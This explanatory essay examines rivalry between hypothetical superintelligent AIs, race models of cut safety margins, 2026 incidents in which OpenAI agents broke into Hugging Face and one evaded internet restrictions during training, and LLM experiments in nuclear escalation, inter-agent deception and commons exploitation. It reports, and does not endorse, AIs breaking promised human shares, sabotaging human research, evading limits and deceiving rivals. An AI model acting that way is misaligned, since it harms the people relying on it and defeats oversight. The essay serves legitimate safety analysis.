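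An AI that wins the rivalry has no selfish reason to give humans their promised share. A commenter on *Superintelligence 28* objects that everyone would support sharing at the start, but whoever gained an advantage probably wouldn't share. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that the parties can verifiably complete soon, so that they don't depend on long-term promises. Humans are also likely to get better terms early. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concentrates on AIs too weak to have a good chance of taking over, because a stronger one might want a substantial fraction of control over the future.

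An early transfer has to be something people can use without A's continued help. Title to land in another galaxy wouldn't qualify. Power plants that people ran themselves, stores of food, and equipment for living without AI-run industry might qualify. A could still take these back, but only by seizing them deliberately, whereas it can withhold a yearly transfer by doing nothing. That difference should matter to an honest AI, which might drift into postponing a transfer but would find it much harder to pretend that an armed seizure was temporary.

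Early payment therefore seems the most likely of the three protections to survive a threat from B, because it leaves A the least to do later. But it doesn't protect people if B itself tries to take the power plants. A may then want the plants back to keep them from B, and people who refuse to return them will need some way to keep both AIs out.

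## Does competition make AIs and their developers cut safety margins?

A can fall behind B by being careful as well as by being generous. Before switching on a stronger version of itself, A can spend weeks checking that the new version will still want humans to have a share, while B keeps growing. The *safety margin* is the extra time, testing and restraint used to make such a step safe, beyond what would be used if only speed mattered. The companies that build AIs face a similar choice, and most of the formal work is about them.

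### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

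Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ.

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − Δ.
2. Winning just below that level is worth about s − Δ to the follower.
3. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the follower, because the leader's AI works with probability s.
4. The follower therefore prefers to win if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

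To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its safety to s = Δ/e, unless Δ is at least as large as e, in which case it can be completely safe. A lead (Δ) of 0.2 and an enmity (e) of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.4 and a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader had chosen 0.7, the follower could have won with a safety level just under 0.5, which would give it a higher payoff than the 0.35 it would get by losing. When the leader chooses 0.4, the follower's payoff is 0.2 whether it wins or loses.

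The follower never builds anything in this example, but the threat that it might leaves both teams much worse off. If the leader could be completely safe without being overtaken, it would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But they would need a binding agreement, because if the leader chose complete safety, the follower could win at a safety level just under 0.8, and winning that way is worth more to it than 0.5.

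In this model, two teams that are exactly level take no precautions, even though that makes disaster certain. This result depends on the assumption that even the smallest cut in safety is enough to win. A note in *Superintelligence 28* points out that a team taking no precautions would often prefer a smaller chance of winning a more valuable world.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Abandoning all precautions adds as much to a team's score as the whole range of capability if μ is 1, but only a third as much if μ is 3. The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give for an enmity of 0.5.

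| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 3 | Five teams, μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 8% | 17% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 16% | 33% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, partly because the second-best team tends to be closer to the best. But they can make it less likely when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 6, where μ measures how much capability matters, the risk of disaster is 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

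Teams are safest when they don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether a small cut to safety would change the result, but they do know it would make their own victory more dangerous. The danger doesn't always rise as teams learn more about each other, although the paper's abstract concludes that it does. The table shows that at μ = 1, teams that know only their own capability are more dangerous than teams that know everyone's.

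Secrecy may also do more harm when rivals can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI, while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate slower than the firms can go. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms may settle into racing or into "pacing", where both hold back. Faster safety progress favours pacing, but racing remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in a model of this kind, presumably because a firm can't respond to cheating it can't see.

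Some experimental evidence suggests that the pressure to cut safety comes from falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants who were losing a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put frontier language models in a race where the unsafe choice always earned more in the current round but added to the accumulated risk the company faced later. The models' policies were more extreme than people's. Neither game put anyone's survival at stake, so they are better evidence of the pressure's direction than of its size.

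### Would each side rather nobody won?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reject the idea that the United States and China are bound to race. They accept, for the sake of argument, the usual reason for racing, which is that the first state with a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They then argue that this would make the race too dangerous to be worth winning:

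- A rival that expected to be at the winner's mercy might attack the project before it was finished.
- An AI that could defeat any army would be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Such a sudden advantage would also require progress so fast that methods of control might not keep up.
- Even an AI that stayed under control would give a few people the means to overthrow their own government.

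Each state would therefore prefer that nobody build a superintelligence, but would build one if it expected the other to. This is a trust dilemma, with the same structure as the stag hunt between A and B. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance that the other state will also show restraint is greater than one in nine, so inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

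That threshold is low because a state gains little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each state would need at least an even chance that the other would hold back before it held back too. If it were worth more than 10, each would race even if it were certain the other would hold back, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

*Racing to the Precipice* is more pessimistic partly because somebody always builds the AI in its model, so a team that holds back lets its rival win. Katzke and Futerman assume that restraint can mean nobody builds it, but they acknowledge that a state might race if it doubted this. For example, the United States might see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China would build one if the United States did not. It would then go ahead, unless an agreement could reduce the chance of China building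 one to below 10 per cent.

Such an agreement would need inspections that show whether a state is complying without exposing its other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which are easy to observe. They note that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. Inspecting A and B would be hard from the start, because each already has data centres and could improve its software inside them without building anything new.

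*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. In its model, a state that races lowers its safety from 1 to 0.85 to improve its chance of winning. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and disaster is worth 0. Suppose two equal states each have an even chance of winning if both pause, racing alone raises a state's chance to 80 per cent, and the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's choice. Pausing is then worth 1 − W/2 and racing 0.88 − 0.2W, so a state does better by keeping to the moratorium if W is below 0.4. How much a state fears losing can matter as much as how dangerous it thinks the technology is.

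### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs its safeguards for more powerful AI. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the race model's prediction for teams that can see each other's progress, where the leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

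But developers did slow down that summer. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

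In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools, including training and evaluation. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

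These decisions count against the idea that no developer will slow down unless its rivals do. They are weaker evidence that a developer would give up its competitive position. Many of the pauses covered only part of a company's work and lasted a few weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run.

Pausing can also help a company's business, because customers don't want an AI that attacks other companies. *Superintelligence 28* quotes Miles Brundage, who doubts that safety and capability always conflict as they do in the race model. Customers may reward responsible companies, and an AI that works closely with people for long periods may need to be safe to be useful. Competition is more likely to weaken precautions that customers can't see, such as checking whether a model would behave differently if it had real power.

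The companies also mostly paused after something had visibly gone wrong, so a dangerous flaw that caused no incident might not lead to a pause. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments and companies complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have done.

Some developers have asked for everyone to show restraint. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which would mean slowing work on AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, according to the news agency ANI. Their statements don't show whether they think they are in a trust dilemma or a Prisoner's Dilemma, because in both games each side prefers everyone slowing down to everyone racing.

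Later that month six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It could still help if the companies are in a trust dilemma and the audits give each one better evidence that the others are being careful. It would probably change little in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a company gains by cutting safety margins even if it trusts the others not to.

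### An AI that fears its successor

A and B face the same choice when they improve themselves, because a successor might not share their values. In Salib's example, developers reward an AI for making paperclips, and it comes to value bending metal into paperclip shapes. It then trains a successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient, and comes to value casting. The successor is better by the standard of the original reward, but the first AI now has a more capable rival for its metal.

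The first AI could give its successor an exact copy of the reward, but not of its own goals, which formed during training and are spread across billions of parameters that nobody can interpret. It also couldn't rely on the successor to reverse any drift in its values because, as Salib points out, the successor would want to keep its new ones.

Salib expects AIs to recognise this danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later become able to do so safely. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, if AIs have any say in it. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, predicts the opposite, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. At present AIs have little say, because a company whose AI refused to help could train another that would.

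Even if A and B were free to refuse, rivalry would weaken their reasons to do so, because refusing to build a successor does not protect A from B's. Suppose A values the outcome where neither improves itself at 1 and being left behind by an improved B at 0.2. Improving itself is worth 0.7 to A whatever B does, because A has a 30 per cent chance of losing its values in the process. A should then improve itself if it thinks B is more than about 38 per cent likely to do the same.

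Salib anticipates this problem and suggests it may be a stag hunt. He thinks AIs might solve it more easily than humans because there may be only a few of them and they might be able to read each other's code, though he admits that understanding the code could be very hard. The AIs might also sabotage human research to stop people from building something stronger. His argument seems to hold for rival AIs that all care about keeping their values and can check on each other, but it fails if one rival doesn't care what its successors want.

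If A is careful, it could then fall behind quickly. Suppose each new version takes two weeks to build, is twice as capable as the last, and has a 95 per cent chance of keeping A's values. Another week of testing raises that chance to 99 per cent. In 30 weeks, A could build 15 untested versions, with a 46 per cent chance of keeping its original values throughout. Or it could build ten tested versions and raise that chance to 90 per cent, but if B skipped the tests, it would be 32 times as capable as A.

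A's concern for humans could also make the race more dangerous. In the race model, the leader's safety depends on how much the follower minds losing. If B leads by 0.2 and A would get half the value of winning from B's success, B can keep its safety level at 0.4 and stay ahead. If B would leave humans nothing, A might consider B's success as bad as a disaster. A would then take almost any risk to win, and B would have to cut its safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead. Humans might still want A to take that risk, since they would get nothing if B succeeded.

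If A leads, it can make the race safer by promising B a share of the prize. If losing is then worth 0.8 to B, a lead of 0.2 is enough for A to be completely safe, provided B believes the promise.

A could also try to keep up by running its present self on more and faster hardware instead of building a smarter successor. Salib considers this kind of self-improvement relatively low-risk, though not completely safe. But it would take more chips and power plants than better software would, so if A chose it to preserve its own values, A might need more of the land it had promised to humans.

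## Do malicious humans give a cooperative AI the same reason to expand?

Even if B never existed, A might still have enemies, because some people would use a powerful technology to kill as many others as they could. Each would be far weaker than A. But if one person could cause a catastrophe, A would have to stop every one of them to keep its promise to everybody else.

A can offer B half the solar system, threaten to retaliate, or count B's data centres. These methods wouldn't work on malicious humans, because A doesn't know who they are, some of them don't mind dying, and nobody could sign an agreement on their behalf. They are easier opponents in one respect, since people without a superintelligence won't overtake A if it leaves them alone for a year.

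### One person in a million

Bostrom makes the general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey, partly because the materials are so hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have built a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might have banned nuclear physics, but scientists would have worked out why. Governments might also have confiscated glass, but people would have kept some. Even in his optimistic scenario, many cities are destroyed.

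Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no authority can reliably settle the most serious disputes between states, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it's true.

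Some people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. In a world of eight billion, that would be over 8,000 people.

Bostrom suggests that winning over half of the malicious humans might reduce the risk from an easily used weapon by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows even roughly how many attackers a catastrophe would take. If the number needed could be anywhere from one to a thousand, with each factor of ten equally likely, halving the number of attackers would prevent a catastrophe in only about a tenth of cases.

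### Why nearly complete protection may not be enough

A is much richer than any of these people, but that may not be enough for it to protect everyone. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled ground invasions and attacks on software. In their models, when attackers and defenders both invest more, the increase favours attackers if both sides were investing little and defenders if both were already investing a lot.

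In the software model, a program contains N flaws that nobody has found yet. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it too. If the attacker finds a of them and the defender finds d, and the two search independently, the attacker has on average

**a × (N − d)/N**

flaws it can use. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
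|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to exploit. Eventually the defender has found nearly all of them. Similarly, half a border wall gives much less than half the protection of a whole one, because an army can go around it.

In the model, nobody adds new flaws during the search, which is rarely true of real software. However, attackers and defenders who used similar AI tools would tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this helps the defender.

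They consider a single attacker, but A faces thousands. Suppose A has repaired nine of the ten flaws, and each attacker finds one of the ten at random. A lone attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding the flaw that A missed. With ten attackers, the chance that at least one finds it is 65 per cent, and with a hundred it is almost certain. To keep the total risk from 8,000 attackers to 1 per cent, A would have to reduce each one's chance of success to about one in 800,000. A may therefore have to invest far more in defence than all its attackers combined.

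In some kinds of conflict, such as Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of missile defence, even matching a large attack isn't enough. If each interceptor has an even chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at, 100 interceptors will let through 50 of 100 missiles on average, and 1,000 will let through 500 of 1,000. A defender would need seven interceptors per missile against the smaller attack, and ten per missile against the larger, to let through fewer than one on average. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. This omission matters because Bostrom's most realistic examples of a black ball are biological.

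Malicious people give A a reason to expand, but not the same reason that B does. A needs industry of roughly B's size to hold B off, and needs more whenever B grows. To stop malicious people, A needs to be able to reach every place where they might act. Once it can, building more industry, such as another continent of solar farms, does little more to stop them.

If B does exist, this need for reach can cause trouble between A and B. Bostrom argues that if one malicious use of a technology could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to leave its citizens unmonitored. B might not bother to monitor the people on its continent, since a disease wouldn't harm its hardware. A would then want sensors and inspectors there, and B could easily see them as preparations for an attack.

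### When malicious people have AIs too

People with superintelligences of their own would be much harder to contain. Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, supposes that developers learn to build AIs that reliably follow orders, and that more and more people acquire one that can improve itself without human help. Eventually, someone will order theirs to hide, build its own factories and attack when it is ready. Herd thinks whoever does this first will probably win, and he expects the worst people to go first because better ones will hesitate to risk mass destruction.

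If he is right, today's malicious humans could control a future B, so A can't assume that they will stay weak. Herd is somewhat reassured that the world has survived the nuclear standoff so far, but notes that the standoff has had only nine participants.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has roughly human breadth of ability.) According to Herd, Byrnes concentrates on early attacks by misaligned AIs, before people have strengthened their networks and institutions, and especially on an AI that starts a full nuclear war. Herd thinks this is less likely because he expects AIs to follow instructions and the first people who control them to avoid apocalyptic attacks.

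Byrnes's concern about timing fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which defenders are worst off before they have covered most of their weak points. A defence that would be excellent in ten years doesn't help against an attack next year. Eli Tyre, whom Herd also cites, points out that conflict will tend to move to whichever methods suit attackers best. An attacker needs only one method that favours offence and that it can prepare with few resources or in secret.

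Herd concludes that the first groups to control such AIs will probably attempt a "pivotal act", a decisive step that prevents anyone else from building one. He would prefer them to declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with minimal force, and share the benefits. He also mentions universal surveillance by a coalition of loosely cooperating AIs and the people who direct them, but doesn't know whether encryption could preserve some privacy under such a system.

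His readers disagreed with him about several things:

- One argued that if attacking first were as easy as Herd fears, responsible people could carry out a pivotal act just as easily. Herd replied that they could still put it off until it was much bloodier, or that the worst person might get there first.
- Another expected defenders to have AIs of their own and far more resources than any attacker. Rapid growth, on this view, helps both sides. Herd answered that decent people would be slower to turn the Moon into a weapons factory.
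- A third pointed out that everyone would have superhuman advice. If an attack were likely to end in disaster for the attacker, the attacker's own AI would say so.

Good advice might restrain an ambitious government, but not someone who wanted the disaster. The argument about resources seems stronger to me, at least while attackers have to hide. An AI confined to a secret factory can't grow as fast as one that can openly buy power plants, unless it gets a long head start before anyone notices.

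Developers could also build AIs that refuse to help with mass murder, whoever asks. But another reader noted that anyone who downloads a model can easily train the refusals out of it.

Surveillance had few defenders in the discussion. One critic thought nobody should be more than 70 per cent confident that it would work technically, since nobody knows exactly what it would have to look for. It would also have to reach failed states and criminal groups, and voters would hate it. This critic preferred to regulate hardware. In one proposal, advanced chips would stop working unless they regularly received certificates issued under an international treaty, so inspectors would watch chip factories instead of people. Herd doubted that the locks would withstand a determined government, and expected better software to make existing chips sufficient soon.

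If chip controls worked, people would keep much more of their privacy. But the controls would work only against dangers that require advanced chips. They wouldn't stop Bostrom's imaginary bomb, which needed nothing more advanced than a battery.

### What people would give up

Bostrom describes how far surveillance might have to go. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, so monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world economic output.

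A could easily spare the resources for this and still leave people all the land and energy it had promised them. In exchange for protection, people would mainly give up privacy and freedom of action, though some would lose more. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would put 800,000 innocent people in prison.

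He recognises that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that people who know they are being recorded may become guarded and conventional. He doesn't try to judge whether the protection would be worth it. With A in charge, cameras that can spot someone preparing a weapon can also spot someone planning to switch A off, so people would lose that means of holding A to its promise. They might keep the whole Earth as their share but have no influence over what happened on it.

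A's concern for people could make this worse. B might not care whether a madman killed a billion humans, so it might leave people alone. A cares a great deal, and the less risk it will accept on their behalf, the less freedom it can leave them. It also could not let each country decide whether to accept surveillance, because a country that refused could be the source of a pandemic that killed people everywhere.

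As a compromise, the AI might wait to install the surveillance system until a threat appears. Bostrom argues that human governments may need to build the system in advance and keep it on standby, since it would take years to set up and a new threat might give only hours or days of warning. An AI that could manufacture and install everything within a week would have a weaker case for putting cameras in people's homes now, but it would still be too slow for a threat that gave only hours of warning.

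### Protection without a central watcher

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favours "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that make attacks fail without giving any central authority more control, such as secure software and cleaner indoor air. If clean air keeps an infection from spreading through a building, nobody has to monitor everyone who enters it.

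Bostrom recommends a similar approach, which he calls "differential technological development". It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. He also suggests restrictions that would affect only a few people. For example, closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own synthesis machines. But he thinks these measures offer only partial protection, and that better timing can't solve the problem if destruction still has the advantage once technology is mature.

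Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. If he is right, A could do a lot of harm by preparing for a weapon that never arrives.

A weakness of distributed defence is that many separate defenders leave gaps. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) raises the possibility that defensive AI could reduce the need for worldwide agreements, but notes that defenders have many weak points to cover. If thousands of organisations are each responsible for securing their own software, an attacker can target one that has neglected it.

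In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose whole business is AI. The break-in suggests that defenders are still a long way from the bottom row of the software table. But it is a single incident, and the agents came from one of the best-funded developers in the world, so we can infer little from it about what a malicious individual could do.

Defenders do have one advantage over attackers who depend on downloadable models, which trail the best closed ones by about four months. If developers gave defenders early access to each new closed model, defenders would have roughly four months to find flaws before anyone could search for them with a comparable downloadable model. That could be enough time for a company that updates its servers every day, but not for a hospital with equipment that nobody has updated in years.

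Four months would probably help less against a new disease, because a vaccine could take longer to test and manufacture. Air filters and protective masks can work against a disease nobody has identified, but people need to have them before it spreads. A could use its factories to make enough for everyone, and most people would probably much prefer that to cameras.

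## How do present AI systems behave among rivals and peers?

A and B are imaginary, but researchers have put today's AI models into small versions of their situation. In some experiments, the models can attack each other. In others, they share a resource that overuse will destroy, or are ordered to shut down another AI. Most of these experiments use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The experimenter turns a model into an "agent" by giving it a role, a description of its situation and a list of possible actions.

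Testing the security dilemma would require changing the conditions of a rivalry one at a time, which few of these experiments do. The closest match is a very simple game.

### Attack or do nothing

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had agents choose between "attack" and "do nothing" each round. The game ended when an agent attacked, or after ten rounds if none did. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini) each played 20 games against copies of themselves under each of four sets of rules, for 320 games in all.

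| Rules | Games that ended in an attack | Average peaceful rounds before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, length unknown, no messages | 65% | 0.02 |
| The same, with three agents | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two agents who know there are ten rounds | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two agents who can send messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

Part of the increase with three agents comes from having one more agent that might attack. But the agents' written reasoning also focused more on their vulnerability and on striking first.

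Peace broke down every time the agents knew how long the game would last. An agent has nothing to lose by attacking in round ten, the last round, because its rival can't retaliate later. If both agents expect an attack in round ten, neither has much reason to hold back in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A might reason similarly about B if it expected their rivalry to end on a known date with a single winner.

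Agents could read each other's messages only from the second round on, but nearly all the attacks came in the first, so reassuring messages from the other side can't explain most of the drop from 65 to 42.5 per cent. Just knowing that messages were possible seems to have made agents less likely to strike. With or without messages, almost every two-agent game of unknown length that got through the first round without an attack stayed peaceful to the end.

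Chupilkin told each agent in the prompt that its best outcome was to attack while the other did nothing, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. A and B are instead in a stag hunt, because both want peace. An agent that attacked may just have been pursuing the outcome it was told was best, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the 65 per cent figure. Chupilkin also didn't vary how easy it was to attack or defend, or whether agents could tell defensive steps from offensive ones, which are the two conditions Jervis thought mattered most.

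### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

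The table gives the share of games in which each model used or threatened nuclear weapons, and its record against the other two.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Wins with no deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

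All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its already extreme choices. But no model chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

That seems to weaken the hope that rivals will find a settlement both prefer to war. The rules of the games may partly explain this, though. Every game had a winner and a loser, so a leader who avoided a war by conceding something got little credit for it.

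GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini cited that record just before GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear attack on the last turn. If B behaved like this, its good conduct when it had plenty of time would be a poor guide for A to what B would do near a deadline. Payne can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the rest of the scenario, because only some scenarios had deadlines.

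Some scenarios set a rising power against a declining one. In every such game, the models argued for acting before the balance of power shifted, as Fearon's account of preventive war would predict. However, the rising power's instructions included a warning that its opportunity might not come again, so much of the argument came from the prompt. Another scenario concerned the fear of a first strike. In one game of it, Claude recognised that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for offensive ones, and de-escalated. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war only once, in this same scenario, by the fourth turn.

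The models also misled each other. When little was at stake, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but at middling levels of violence its actions went further than its announcements 70 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 was more predictable in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned that they could safely pressure it. Payne reports a similar result from a 2025 tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, with nearly 32,000 decisions by an earlier generation of models. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous for them among hostile opponents, while Gemini exploited opponents that cooperated. These results modestly support Carlsmith's worry that scruples are a handicap against a rival that has none.

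Older models escalated too. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues put AI agents in charge of eight nations. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, and arms races developed quickly even from a neutral start. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues found models more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

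A government that asked one of these models for advice in a crisis would have good reason to worry about the answer. It is much harder to infer anything about a superintelligence such as B, which would have aims of its own and might plan for years. In the simulations, a model faces no consequences if it loses, and its bombs harm no one. The models learned from a great deal of writing about the Cold War and may have been imitating the leaders in it, especially as Payne gave the leaders they played personalities (one was unpredictable and tolerant of risk). The three models also learned from much of the same text, so their escalation should not be counted as three independent pieces of evidence.

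### Sharing with a king

The human share depends on how a powerful AI treats weaker parties, and experiments on shared resources come closer to measuring that. One widely used test, GovSim, gives five copies of one model a resource that grows back unless they take too much of it (*Reproducibility Study of “Cooperate or Collapse”*, 2025).

The agents in GovSim have equal power, but *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) makes one agent more powerful than the others. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120. Whatever they leave doubles each round, up to $120, so together they can take half the pool every round without running it down. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses.

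In the first version, all four agents choose at once and each can take up to $30. In the second, a "boss" moves last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, a "king" moves last and can take everything that is left. In the fourth, the king can also tell the others how big the pool is, truthfully or not. Borah ran each version five times per model. For six of the eleven models, the table shows the number of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

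| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Models that shared a common pool well as equals mostly failed to do so once one of them ruled the others. Across all eleven models, the pool collapsed sooner when the powerful agent took a larger share of what remained.

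But a king who ruined the pool usually hurt itself as well. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves in the pool. Suppose the other three take $15 each, so that $75 remains. If the king also takes $15, it earns 5 + 15 = 20 that round and the pool recovers, so it can do this for twelve rounds and earn 240. If it takes the whole $75, it earns 25 that round and nothing afterwards.

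Much of the damage therefore came from bad planning, which a superintelligence would probably avoid. Better planning would protect the weaker agents only while the king still needed the pool. Borah describes in detail two runs that lasted to the end, one with GPT-4o and one with o3. In both, the king took very little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one. An AI that preserved humans because they were useful might likewise treat them well for a long time, then take a large share for itself once it no longer needed them.

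Five runs per version is a small sample, and the weaker agents had no way to resist or replace the king. Results from these games also vary widely between models. In one version of the commons game in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents lasted an average of 10.8 rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.8 with Qwen 3.5 Flash.

Other simulations put the agents' own survival at risk. In *The Energy Society* (2026), every word an agent produces, including its reasoning, uses up part of its budget, and the agent stops running when the budget is gone. Larger models consistently spent more than they gained, even after the experimenters removed the extra charge for being large, and smaller models were unexpectedly resilient. When the agents were competing, some of their recommendations served their own interests. The larger models did badly mainly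 because they used too many words, so these results are weak evidence about which AI would win a struggle for land and power plants.

Experimenters can try to avoid putting motives into the prompt. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) gives its agents no goal of surviving. It tells them only what is around them and what they can do, and removes any agent whose energy runs out. But a grid with scarce energy and other players resembles many games that people have written about, so the setup might still suggest to a model what goals a player should have.

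### Protecting another AI from shutdown

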